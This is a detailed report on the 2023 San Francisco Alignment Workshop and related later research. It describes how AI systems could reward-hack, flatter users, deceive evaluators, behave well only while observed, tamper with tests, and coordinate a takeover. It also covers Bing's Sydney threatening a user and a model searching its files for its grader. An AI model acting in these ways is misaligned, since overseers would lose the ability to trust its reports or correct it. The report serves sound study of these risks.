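# The first Alignment Workshop, San Francisco, February 2023

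## Why the workshop was held and who organised it

The San Francisco Alignment Workshop, held on 27 and 28 February 2023, was a meeting on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. The organisers described the 80 attendees as leading researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The organisers wanted them to hear and challenge the case that very capable AI might not do what its makers intend. Much of that case had been developed outside machine learning, and the organisers expected that many attendees had never encountered it first-hand.

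### Organisers, venue and recordings

The fullest public account of who organised the workshop is in *Alignment Workshop talks* (Ngo, 2023), a short notice on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. It credits researchers from the companies OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and from Cambridge and New York University. Richard Ngo posted the notice on 28 September 2023 to announce that recordings and transcripts were available online. They cover seven main talks and nineteen short "lightning" talks, with many of the audience's questions and interruptions left in.

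Ngo named no individual organisers, but the recorded talks give evidence of Ngo's own role. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, introduced Ngo at around that time as a researcher at OpenAI. The transcript of *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky* (Cotra, 2023) records Ngo introducing the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. In *Aligning Massive Models* (Steinhardt, 2023), the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt joked that "Richard" had asked for a talk about problems only. A "Richard" also kept time during *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023). Both are presumably Ngo, who would then have chaired the workshop and at least partly planned its programme. The organisers from the other four institutions remain unnamed. Ngo did not explain how the organisers chose their 80 guests, but did offer a form to machine learning researchers who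 wanted to attend a later workshop.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, now hosts the recordings and treats the meeting as the first in its own series. Its event page, *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*, and its series page, *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*, both call the meeting "inaugural". Yet both pages credit researchers from AI labs and universities with organising it, much as Ngo did, and neither mentions work by FAR.AI itself. FAR.AI's end-of-year review, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), also suggests that it was not the organiser. The review counts two workshops that year with around 150 participants in total, and describes a New Orleans workshop that drew about 140 researchers and a small international dialogue between senior scientists. Those two events account for the whole total, so it cannot include the San Francisco meeting of 80 people.

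The New Orleans workshop of December 2023 is therefore the first in the series that FAR.AI is known to have run. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, recommended a grant of $166,500 to FAR.AI for it, and *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) calls FAR.AI the host. Ngo spoke at both events, introducing Cotra in San Francisco and giving the opening remarks in New Orleans. FAR.AI had existed since July 2022 and may have helped with the San Francisco workshop, but its public accounts do not establish that it did.

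The venue is also uncertain. It was most likely OpenAI's San Francisco offices, but this rests on taking one offhand remark literally. Steinhardt said "since we're at OpenAI" as he turned to language models. Cotra told the audience that some of them had seen the same talk before "if you were at OpenAI", but she was referring to an earlier occasion, and she could have said this at OpenAI or elsewhere. FAR.AI's event page gives only the city.

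The event page's dates are the ones to use, because FAR.AI's pages for the recordings are dated a day early. The pages for single talks are dated 26 February, the day before the workshop began, and the page for the second day's lightning talks is dated 27 February. The New Orleans pages are also a day early. *AGI Safety* (Gleave, 2023), a talk by FAR.AI's chief executive, is dated 9 December, although that workshop opened on the 10th.

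### What the audience already knew

The speakers assumed a good deal of knowledge about machine learning. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers until the outputs improve by some measure. Training methods differ mainly in where that measure comes from.

In supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers, such as recordings of speech with their transcripts, and the network learns to reproduce the answers. Pre-training, the first stage in building a language model, needs no such labels. The network processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results from a rule called the reward function, and becomes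 more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. FAR.AI noted in *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023) that nobody can write such a function by hand for realistic tasks, so developers have to learn it from human data.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual way of doing that for chatbots. In the process Steinhardt described, annotators first write good answers to questions, and developers train the pre-trained model to imitate them. Imitation limits the model to what annotators can write and gives no way to mark an output as especially bad, so annotators also rate the model's own outputs. Reinforcement learning needs far more ratings than a budget for human annotators allows, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the annotators' ratings. The chatbot then learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Its target is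 therefore predicted human approval, which is a proxy for actual approval, which is itself a proxy for what people want.

Steinhardt showed the effect by asking three versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The version with only pre-training continued with similar questions about bombs and manslaughter instead of answering, apparently because such questions tend to appear in lists on the internet. A later version, trained on human preferences, answered the question. The next version refused, after a further change in training that Steinhardt could not describe because he was outside OpenAI.

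Earlier that February, Microsoft had released a chatbot for its Bing search engine, code-named Sydney internally, to a first group of users. Users soon published conversations in which it turned hostile or argued against plain facts. In the exchange that Steinhardt showed on screen, a user, Marvin von Hagen, asked the chatbot what it knew about him and what it honestly thought of him. It searched the web and found that he had tweeted about a prompt injection attack on it, an input designed to make a model disregard its developer's instructions. It then described him as a threat to its security and privacy. In other versions of the dialogue, it tried to persuade him that the attack had never worked and that he had imagined it. Over the two days, several speakers came back to Sydney's behaviour, which was public, had been seen by everyone, and was plainly not what Microsoft had wanted.

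### Sutskever's account of two fields

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, opened the workshop. He said in *Opening Remarks* (Sutskever, 2023) that the meeting was held because progress had been fast enough to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, "not difficult to imagine". Two fields were asking related questions about AGI but, until recently, had hardly spoken to each other.

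Sutskever said that alignment came out of science fiction, and meant this partly as praise. Its early thinkers looked beyond the technology of their day. They asked what would happen if an AI could do research, write programs, design chips and manage the work of combining these, and under what conditions the outcome would be good for people. Machine learning's founders were equally bold. In the 1940s and 1950s they wondered whether computers could learn and whether artificial neural networks could work like brains, and some expected human-level AI within about five years.

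They were wrong, and a long period of disappointment followed, known as an "AI winter". Sutskever blamed the winter for the division between the fields. Computers were too slow for neural networks to do anything useful, so symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, dominated for decades. Researchers who stayed with machine learning came to think of progress as rare and precious. When deep learning (the training of large, many-layered networks) began to succeed in the 2010s, people still expected progress to stop each year. Talk of superintelligence sounded unhinged to someone who had spent a career getting programs to read tiny images of handwritten digits. Sutskever thought this attitude was reasonable in the 1990s and 2000s, and perhaps even in the early 2010s, but out of date by the end of that decade.

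This is Sutskever's own recollection of an attitude "which I perceived". It explains why machine learning researchers doubted that AGI was near, but it explains less well why they ignored safety, since people can avoid a subject because they have nothing to measure as easily as out of pessimism. Cotra noticed that many of the first day's talks tried to tie speculative arguments to concrete measurements, which suggests that the lack of anything to measure mattered a good deal. Computer scientists had also worried about powerful machines before. Ten months later, Gleave reminded the New Orleans audience that AGI safety "is not a new idea" and traced it back to Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science.

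Sutskever recommended the first two chapters of *Profiles of the Future*, by the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, to make the audience less sceptical. Clarke collected statements in which experts confidently called atomic energy, rocketry and spaceflight impossible shortly before each was achieved, and he blamed these errors on a "failure of imagination". Sutskever hoped the workshop would make its audience less prone to this failure. Clarke's examples are good evidence against anyone who declares AGI impossible, but they are little help in predicting when it will arrive, because he chose cases in which the doubters were wrong. Sutskever had just described a case in which the optimists were wrong, when the founders of machine learning expected human-level AI in five years.

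Sutskever's practical aim was to make AGI safety mainstream in machine learning by concentrating on the basic questions of what the problems are and why they are hard.

### Why alignment should get harder

Sutskever raised an objection that a machine learning researcher might well make: engineers have always made AI systems do what they want, so why should this change? He answered it by going through the training methods one by one.

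Sutskever saw little to worry about in supervised learning. People produce the transcripts and translations and can read them, so they have a fair idea of what the network is learning to imitate. But readable data does not guarantee a predictable network. FAR.AI pointed out in its *2023 Alignment Research Updates* that image classifiers, a standard product of supervised learning, perform badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool them, and on data unlike what they saw in training.

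Sutskever said pre-training is harder because nobody knows exactly what a network learns from so much text, which makes its behaviour harder to predict. His evidence was that language models make things up and that Sydney had a personality its makers did not intend. Both were true in February 2023, but they may not support his explanation. Steinhardt explained invented facts more simply, by the training objective. The likeliest continuation of a text is often not the best answer, and people on the internet seldom write "I don't know". This gap between what developers reward and what they want would exist even if they understood the network perfectly. Sydney is even less clear as evidence. Sutskever said that reinforcement learning had become an integral part of chatbots, and Cotra guessed that Sydney also received standing instructions at the start of each conversation, so nobody at the workshop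 could trace its behaviour to pre-training alone. Steinhardt's first GPT-3 example illustrates the point more clearly because pre-training was the only stage.

Sutskever cared most about the reinforcement learning step, which involves two arguments, one stronger than the other. The first is over-optimisation, in which a system trained hard against a learned reward model finds outputs that score well but are not what people wanted. Steinhardt cited experiments in which Pan and colleagues and Gao and colleagues had already measured this. With more optimisation, the measured reward kept rising while the true objective rose and then fell. Sutskever thought this problem was manageable in the near term.

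The second argument is that reinforcement learning is creative. Sutskever's example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself and found a new way of playing a game that people had refined over thousands of years. Such a system can reach solutions that people may not understand at all. If it acted in the real world over weeks or months to achieve an outcome that people judge to be good, its surprises would make "the antics of Sydney seem very modest".

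The creativity was real, but Sutskever's worry about it was an extrapolation. The rules of a board game define winning exactly, so a strange winning move is still a win and does no harm. The danger comes from combining that inventiveness with a reward that only approximates what people want, and in early 2023 the evidence for the combination came from small experiments and chatbots. Sutskever also overstated the role of reinforcement learning when he said that every stunning example of creativity in AI came from it. Minutes earlier he had called image generators incredible, and those learn mostly by imitating existing pictures. A result from FAR.AI gives his worry some separate support. A team led by Tony Wang found that Go programs of the AlphaGo type, which play better than any human, lose badly to certain adversarial strategies. Years of superhuman play had not revealed the weakness, so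 excellent results are poor evidence that people know what such a system has learned.

The ladder from easy to hard leaves out the fact that reinforcement learning was both a main tool of alignment and, for Sutskever, the main source of future trouble. In Steinhardt's demonstration, human feedback made GPT-3 more responsive to what its users asked, even in French when the feedback had been in English. The real dispute was over whether the benefit or the trouble would dominate as systems grew more capable, and nothing available in February 2023 could settle it.

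Sutskever's final examples were openly speculative. In one, an AI writes a program of 100,000 lines, which people can test but cannot read in full, so they would need some control over the process that produced it. In another, an AI runs a company or a research lab. In a third, an AI is clever enough to do well in training and become a doctor "while in reality it wants to be a YouTuber". This was a joking example of what researchers call deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because that serves a different goal it would pursue later. Sutskever offered no evidence that any model did this and promised a talk on the subject. He ended by saying that, at a minimum, if such a powerful technology misbehaves, the fault should lie with the humans operating it and not with the technology.

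### The programme

Steinhardt spoke next and tried to bridge the disconnect Sutskever had described. The first day dealt mainly with problems. Steinhardt connected failures of existing models to possible later ones, and Cotra asked whether safety tests would still work on models that understood their own situation. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, described how AI systems might take control from people. Most of the research directions came on the second day. The remaining main speakers were Jan Leike of OpenAI, on human feedback for tasks that people find hard to judge; Chris Olah of Anthropic, on the inner workings of neural networks; and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who surveyed the field. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks (2023) began with the challenges earlier speakers had raised, and included weaponised AI and people who might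 use AI to make bioweapons. Such misuse falls outside Sutskever's minimum standard, which covers only the technology's own misbehaviour.

The lightning talks, nine on the first day and ten on the second, were more varied than the main talks and included sceptics. Boaz Barak of Harvard argued for a focus on the medium term. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then at Google, questioned a premise of the main talks, that a very intelligent AI would pursue its goals consistently. In a written version from 9 March, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess theory", in which agents tend to act less consistently as they grow smarter and may even sabotage themselves. If that is right, a superintelligent system is unlikely to have a single hidden aim, and its failures would look more like confusion. On the second day, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon argued for checking the output of language models by hand, Sam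 Bowman of New York University spoke about measuring progress in scalable oversight (the use of AI assistance to help people judge AI work), and Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, discussed hidden backdoors in language models.

Ngo's list of recordings does not include a talk by Rohin Shah of DeepMind, which was probably the one Sutskever had promised. Christiano credited an explanation of deceptive alignment to "Rohin", and Cotra referred to him on goal misgeneralisation, where a model learns a goal that fits its training but diverges from the intended one elsewhere. The published first day therefore lacks the fullest treatment of an idea that both Cotra and Christiano relied on.

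## Three talks on how AI could come to act against its makers

The talks by Steinhardt, Cotra and Christiano form one argument that starts with failures of existing models and ends with the loss of human control. As of February 2023, Steinhardt's part had the most experimental support and Christiano's the least.

### Steinhardt: failures that appear with scale

Steinhardt pointed out that much of what a designer intends is implicit. Someone who gives a system a task also expects it not to break the law or hurt anyone, but may not think to specify this until a deployed system violates that expectation.

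His first example was a traffic simulator that civil engineers use. A reinforcement learning program controlled one of the cars merging onto a highway, and its reward was the mean velocity of all the cars. A small network learned to time its merge so that nobody had to slow down, and a somewhat larger one did this more smoothly. A still larger network blocked the on-ramp by stopping its car there. No more cars could join the highway, so those already on it drove fast.

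An example with invented numbers shows why this scores well. If ten cars merge normally and all travel at 25 miles per hour, the mean speed is 25. If one car stands still on the ramp and the other nine travel at 30, the mean is (9 × 30 + 0) / 10 = 27. The blockade earns a higher reward, although one car never arrives. Scoring well on the measured reward in a way the designer did not want is called reward hacking. Mean speed was a bad choice of reward, but the smaller networks drove sensibly under it, so the designers had no reason to notice. Steinhardt suggested rewarding a short mean commute instead, which would count a stranded car heavily.

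Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe, followed a similar pattern in language models. It was largely absent in models with up to about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) but appeared in larger ones. Large models also answered factual questions less accurately when the conversation suggested the user had little education. Steinhardt credits these results to Perez and colleagues in his blog post *Emergent deception and emergent optimization*, which he drafted shortly before Sydney's release. He adds that models with only pre-training are sycophantic too. Human feedback therefore cannot be the only cause. Steinhardt did not know why internet text, which is full of disagreement, would teach a model to agree.

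He expected two further capabilities to emerge, deception and optimization, and defined both without reference to what a model intends. Deception is misleading output that earns the model a higher reward, so a mistake counts only if it raises the reward. Longer conversations should make deception easier, because a model can adapt to one person instead of misleading every possible annotator at once. Optimization is a search through many possible actions for ones that achieve a goal, and a wider search means more optimization.

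FAR.AI's transcript breaks off after about 22 minutes, as Steinhardt introduces an imaginary digital assistant whose task is to improve its user's long-term success and well-being. In the blog post, which continues the example, the assistant could score better by gradually persuading the user to settle for easier goals, because ambitious ones are hard to achieve.

The post also gives two rules for predicting what will emerge. One is to look for abilities that current models lack and that would reduce their errors in training. The other is to look for complex strategies that beat simple ones only when a model can carry them out well. For example, writing out intermediate steps makes small models' answers worse and very large models' answers better.

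Deception fits the second rule. Steinhardt supposed that annotators rate a typical good answer 6 out of 7, an undetected deceptive answer 6.5 and a detected one 1. If deception succeeds with probability *p*, its expected rating is 6.5*p* + (1 − *p*), which exceeds 6 only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. An increase in a model's success rate from 90% to 92% would therefore be enough to make deception score higher than honesty. Developers might see few clumsy attempts at deception before they saw competent ones. Steinhardt expected deception to increase more gradually in practice, because the chance of success differs from question to question.

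The ratings were hypothetical, and Steinhardt acknowledged in the post that a useful capability might never emerge, because training may level off first or other abilities may serve the same purpose. He put the chance that both deception and optimization would lead to reward hacking in future models at more than 50%, which is a much weaker claim than saying that people will lose control of AI.

### Cotra: why good test results can mislead

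An obvious response to Steinhardt's examples is to measure bad behaviour and train it away. Cotra thought good measurements and laboratory demonstrations were probably the most important technical progress researchers could make, but she worried about how to interpret the results once models have situational awareness, which means knowing that they are models, how developers train and test them, and what their overseers can check.

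Cotra called the concept vague and expected researchers to break it down into more specific skills. Models in early 2023 had only the beginnings of it. They could write code for OpenAI's programming interface, for example, but could not reliably make the code call the model that wrote it. Cotra expected models to improve because developers benefit when models know such things about themselves. A chatbot that knows when its training data ends can say it does not know about later events instead of inventing them.

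Cotra called the danger "playing the training game". A model that pursues reward and understands its position would be helpful while people monitor it and can retrain it, because helpfulness then earns the most reward. If it later had enough power that people could not correct it, it could earn more by seizing the computers that set its reward, and it would stop being helpful. A model with a quite different goal would have a similar reason to behave well, because people would retrain it if it behaved badly.

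Cotra illustrated the problem with three graphs of safety tests. She invented all three, and none records an experiment.

| Hypothetical trend | Hopeful reading | Fearful reading |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models need fewer examples of good behaviour: tens of thousands at 10 billion parameters, 1,000 at 100 billion, about three at 10 trillion | Large models are inclined to be safe and need little training | Large models quickly work out what people want to see, whatever they would do unobserved |
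| Models trained on feedback from weak reviewers also satisfy much better reviewers | Models act as if a better reviewer is always watching | Models have worked out how good the best reviewers are, and behave well only where those could catch them |
| As models grow, training them only not to manipulate users also stops them inserting bugs in code | Models have become helpful in general | Models can predict what other tests people might devise |

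The second graph used ten levels of code review, from a minute's glance to a long study by an expert. In Cotra's made-up data, training with level 1 feedback produces good behaviour only at level 1. Training up to level 2 produces good behaviour up to level 4, and training up to level 3 produces it up to level 9. If the trend continues, training up to level 4 produces it at all ten levels. Since no reviewer is better than level 10, no one can check whether the good behaviour extends any further.

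One audience member did not see the harm in this, since code that passes the best human review may be better than anything people write. Cotra agreed that there would be little harm if developers knew the limits of what they could check and gave the model only work within them, but she thought competition might push them to go further. Another person suggested keeping models from knowing whether they were in training. Cotra thought this was worth trying but difficult, because a widely used model changes the world it reads about. To convince a model in 2025 that it was still in training in 2023, developers would have to hide every sign of its effects from it, along with information that makes it useful.

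Good scores fit both readings, so they cannot rule out the worrying one. Cotra did not claim that this one was more likely. She proposed checking whether a model is capable of the reasoning that the worrying reading requires, examining the model's internal activity, and seeing how models with deliberately limited situational awareness behave on the same tests.

### Christiano: from misaligned systems to loss of control

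Christiano warned that his talk was "a little bit on the crazier end" and entirely non-technical. It described the route to catastrophe he considered most likely. His scenario begins in an economy where AI systems already run factories and data centres, write most code, handle lawsuits and do most trading. Christiano did not say when this would happen, but noted that yearly doubling soon turns billions of dollars of economic impact into trillions, a thousandfold increase that takes about ten years.

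Few people in this economy would understand the most important domains in detail. Developers would increasingly train AI systems on outcomes, letting a system act and then rewarding it if they liked the measured result. Other AI systems would do most of the monitoring. Christiano expected all this even in good futures. When an audience member asked why it mattered whether people understood, he replied that most people already trust things they do not understand, such as an Amazon warehouse. Another audience member pointed out that a failure of the power grid could already kill a large fraction of humanity. Christiano agreed that dependence on machines was not new, and said the striking claim was that AI systems might want to take over. He thought people would probably have coped if every deep learning system of 2023 had turned on them at once.

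He gave two reasons why AI systems might pursue this. The first is reward hacking. Training on outcomes favours any behaviour that produces good measurements, including corrupting the measurement process. Christiano's examples ranged from flattering evaluators, to tampering with tests and records, to taking control from the people who assign the reward. Developers will penalise the tampering they catch, but a system can avoid penalties either by never tampering or by tampering only when nobody can detect and correct it. Christiano did not know which of these behaviours training would produce.

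An audience member asked why a system would keep moving to more dangerous behaviour. Christiano thought it probably would not do so step by step, because people catch minor tampering and a capable system would come to treat it as a mistake and stop. Developers would then see improvement whichever lesson the system had learned.

The second reason is deceptive alignment, in which a model with a hidden goal, such as its own survival, scores well so that training does not change that goal. A reward hacker, by contrast, pursues the score itself. Either might behave perfectly while people remain in control.

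The longest objection was that developers need not build systems that take the reward at face value. A system could stay uncertain about its true objective and treat everything people tell it as evidence of what they care about. It would then have little reason to falsify the evidence. The transcript is garbled here and runs the speakers together, but the reply is evidently Christiano's. He was interested in such methods but said they depend on what the system initially believes people might want and how it interprets the evidence. If either is wrong, the system can still settle on the wrong objective. Many of the remedies he had considered over the years seemed plausible to him, but none seemed great.

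Other systems could stop or report a single rebel, so Christiano still had to explain why many would fail together. He answered that systems built in similar ways may share the same flaw, and he compared their position to that of people deciding whether to join a coup. Such a situation has two equilibria, or outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course alone. In one, every system cooperates with people because the others would stop a rebel. In the other, every system joins the takeover because it expects the rest to join. A war could move the world from the first to the second by weakening human control. A cascade could do the same, with each system that defects making success look more likely to the next.

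Someone asked whether AI systems might take over a single country first. Christiano said this depended on their goals. Short-sighted systems would cause small local failures, which would be valuable evidence. But if developers used those failures only as examples of what not to do, later systems might learn that an attempt has to be big enough to succeed.

Christiano considered his conclusions plausible, at "tens of percent", but not very likely. He also made the testable prediction that, if the problems were real, compelling laboratory demonstrations would probably provide clear evidence of them first. He was less confident that anyone would act on that evidence, and doubted that even a chatbot threatening its user would halt development.

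### Two sceptical lightning talks

Both Cotra and Christiano imagined systems that pursue goals consistently and plan far ahead. Two lightning talks on the same day challenged this picture. FAR.AI's page for *Lightning Talks (Day 1)* (2023) has no transcript, but both speakers also made their arguments in essays.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the "hot mess theory" with a small survey of researchers he knew. Four of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and machine learning models. Five then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed set of goals explains the entity's behaviour. Among living creatures, organisations and models alike, the entities ranked as smarter were ranked as less coherent.

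Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and gave good reasons for caution. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and they may have judged clever behaviour incoherent because they could not follow it. A system can also become more effective as it becomes less coherent. For example, if its raw ability triples while the share it applies coherently halves, its effective ability still rises by 50%. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub similarly objected that a system's influence on its surroundings matters more than its coherence. The theory's more useful implication is that incoherent systems should give warning by failing visibly throughout their development, while a coherent deceiver would seem cooperative until the end.

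Barak recommended the medium term for usefulness as well as alignment. In a related essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, he and Edelman argued that AI with long-term goals would compete against people using AI tools for short-term tasks, not against unaided people. Others can judge the result of a short-term task, such as a program or a bridge design, on its merits, but a long-term strategy can be tested only by carrying it out. Because the world is chaotic, extra intelligence improves forecasts only up to some horizon, beyond which even the cleverest planner does no better than a rule of thumb. They concluded that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

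Part of their evidence came from Swedish army entrance tests, in which heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. This suggests that companies do not choose leaders by test scores alone, but it does not rule out an advantage for a far more intelligent leader.

In the Alignment Forum discussion of the same essay, a commenter pointed out that long-term goals could arise even if developers wanted only short-term work. Developers who discover tampering late and penalise it may be selecting for models that look further ahead, and the commenter guessed at a 40% chance that this would cause serious problems. Deceptive alignment can also arise on any task, and the commenter's guess for serious problems from that was 25%. One reply in the essay's defence was that deceptive alignment would have to happen extremely consistently to defeat its argument.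 Another was that misaligned AI would hurt businesses much as a dishonest employee does, so they would have reason to prevent it. Barak has since joined OpenAI's alignment team.

### What later experiments found

Cotra's concern about tests became practical within three years. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) described what Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, saw in its own tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases that it might be in a test. During one long reinforcement learning run at OpenAI, the rate of such statements rose from 2% at an early checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to 20.6% at a late one. The late version also regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it.

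These remarks seem to affect behaviour. Covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed them from a model's written reasoning and decreased when they inserted them. The effect was only partial, and Hobbhahn did not know why. Models may weigh several considerations at once, or they may still suspect a test without the written remark, so counting remarks can understate their awareness.

Cotra had expected that it would be hard to hide the date from a model. Models' situational awareness had grown quickly, but it was still patchy. Some models that Hobbhahn's team tested were wrong about the date or about which newer models existed, and treated accurate details as signs of a test, so the team had to fit its scenarios to the models' mistakes.

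Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues ran the closest test of the training game, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026) and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that serves its developers looks the same as one that serves the grader when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers created a conflict between the two. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used training rather than a prompt, which would have been simpler, because a capable model might have recognised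 the prompt as a test.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for a coding task. At an early checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy did so 24% of the time. At a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second honesty test gave a similar result. The model also sided increasingly with the grader on harmless matters of coding style, over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Its choices among those three changed much less.

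To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to reward-hack. In one, the average shift towards the grader on a coding-style choice was 86 points, against 33 in the unmodified model. In a weaker reward hacker, it was 15 points, against 2.

These results support a central premise of Cotra's talk, that good behaviour can depend on what a model predicts its evaluators will reward. They are also evidence that work isn't safe just because a grader can easily judge it, since the model followed the grader even on coding style. Steinhardt's forecast of reward hacking has also come true in released models. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

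The evidence for the rest of the argument is weaker. Hobbhahn's 20.6% and the 87% come from the same o3 training run, so they are not independent. The checkpoints had received no safety training, and on two of the four main coding tests the rise in reward-seeking was small or uncertain. The measure also does not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect another goal, so it cannot establish deceptive alignment. Neither study tested whether many systems would turn against people together.

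Christiano predicted that laboratory evidence would emerge, and for reward hacking it has. But such demonstrations are a poor guide to how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic cautioned in 2026 that it found its own examples by deliberately searching for failures.

Sohl-Dickstein's alternative has gained some experimental support too. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, separated models' errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. As tasks became harder and the models reasoned for longer, variance made up more of the error. A critical reply, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that a large share of variance does not make the remaining bias harmless, and that the paper mostly assumes that models are not deceptive. The o3 results show why the objection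 matters, since a model can be erratic on hard problems and still consistently favour whatever it believes its grader rewards.

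## Three talks on what researchers could do

According to the first day's talks, evaluators are in a weak position because a model may behave well only where they can catch it misbehaving. To help them, Leike proposed using AI assistants to help people judge a model's work, and Olah proposed studying a model's internal parts to learn how it reaches its answers. Hendrycks doubted that any single method would be enough and surveyed many partial ones.

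### Leike: using AI to judge AI

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, expected RLHF to fail once tasks became too hard for people to judge reliably, because their ratings would no longer be a good guide for training. AI progress lets models take on harder tasks, but it does not make people better at judging the results. Leike's remedy was scalable oversight, which relies on the premise that evaluation is easier than generation. For example, a programmer may never find a subtle bug in a large program, but can confirm it quickly if a second model points to the faulty line and supplies an input that triggers the failure.

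Leike saw the same pattern in sport, where spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and in shopping for a phone. Computer science has a formal version of this pattern. Most researchers believe that NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, is larger than P, the class of problems it can solve quickly.

Leike mentioned some exceptions from cryptography. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than judging whether a scribble is your signature. An audience member replied that digital signatures fit the rule, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of a secret key can easily produce it. Leike needed the rule to hold only for academic research, and for alignment research in particular.

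Leike arranged tasks in levels. People can judge level 1 tasks without help, so developers can train a model on them with ordinary RLHF. That model becomes an assistant, and the tasks people can judge with its help form level 2. A model trained on level 2 tasks then helps people judge level 3, and so on. Writing a large program might be a level 2 task if the assistant can find the bugs. If proving a bug exists takes a complicated test case, people may need another assistant to check the test case for mistakes. He said developers would have to divide the work so that these checks are never circular.

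The weak point is that people have to trust the higher assistants, whose work they cannot check directly. Leike worried that a model would learn to recognise the levels better than its developers could. It might notice a level 4 task during level 3 training and conclude that it could do whatever it liked. This is close to Cotra's worry about tests. Leike did not know how developers would tell which level a task was on.

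One audience member brought up a surprising result from around 1990 about interactive proofs. In such a proof, a weak verifier asks a much more powerful prover partly random questions, and the prover may lie. The verifier can still check any claim in a very large class of problems called PSPACE, such as a claim that White can force a win at chess, without being able to find the winning moves. But the proof works by turning the claim into statements about polynomials, and the speaker had tried and failed to find an analogy outside mathematics.

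Someone else asked why developers should go beyond level 2. Leike agreed that level 2 would take them very far. He guessed that people already do some work at higher levels but are bad at judging it, and gave economic policy as an example.

### A trial with planted flaws

Leike most wanted the audience to remember a way of measuring whether an assistant helps. A good test needs real tasks that are too hard for people to judge alone, but it also needs a known right answer, which such tasks usually lack. Leike credited the solution to a colleague at the workshop, probably William Saunders, whose surname the transcript garbles. It has four steps:

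1. Researchers take a question that someone really asked a chatbot, together with the chatbot's answer.
2. A person or a model plants a flaw in the answer. If people do this, the researchers can discard any flaws that other people find easily.
3. Each judge sees either the original or the flawed answer, never both. Some judges work alone and others have an assistant.
4. The judges say which version they have seen or, better, identify the flaw.

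If judges working alone find 30 of 100 planted flaws and judges with an assistant find 50, the assistant has raised the detection rate by 20 percentage points. The test must also include the original answers, because otherwise a judge who called everything flawed would get a perfect score.

An audience member objected that editing an answer may change its statistics in ways unrelated to the flaw, so a judge might detect the edit and miss the error. Leike agreed that this could be hard to avoid, especially if the assistant recognises the sort of text a model writes when asked for a mistake. Steinhardt asked how strong the model that plants the flaws should be. Leike wanted it to be as strong as the assistant, ideally the same model, so that the assistant could know about the flaw. But using the same model also makes the edit easier to recognise, and Leike left open how much this would matter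 in practice.

Another method, sandwiching, compares the assisted judges with experts the researchers trust. Leike considered it useful but less general, because it works only where such experts exist.

OpenAI had already run an experiment of this kind on summaries, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Labelers looked for flaws in summaries written by a model, by people, and by people who had deliberately planted a subtle flaw. Labelers who also saw critiques written by a model found more flaws in all three kinds of summary, gave lower ratings, and took only a little longer, mainly because they had more to write down.

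Most of the flaws that assisted labelers reported drew on a model's critique, and the labelers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. They used about as many critiques as the number of flaws that labelers found unaided, so the total number of reported flaws rose but did not double. Minor flaws and complaints about a summary's coverage increased most, while complaints about accuracy rose only modestly.

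Leike acknowledged that the effect was still fairly subtle. An audience member noticed that the planted flaws seemed easier to find than the flaws in the model's own summaries, and Leike replied that people tend to plant flaws that are not very difficult. The experiment is good evidence that critiques help people find faults, but weaker evidence that they help people reach the right verdict. A persuasive but mistaken critique could also increase the number of faults people report. Summaries are also much easier to check than the work Leike had in mind.

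### Handing alignment research to AI

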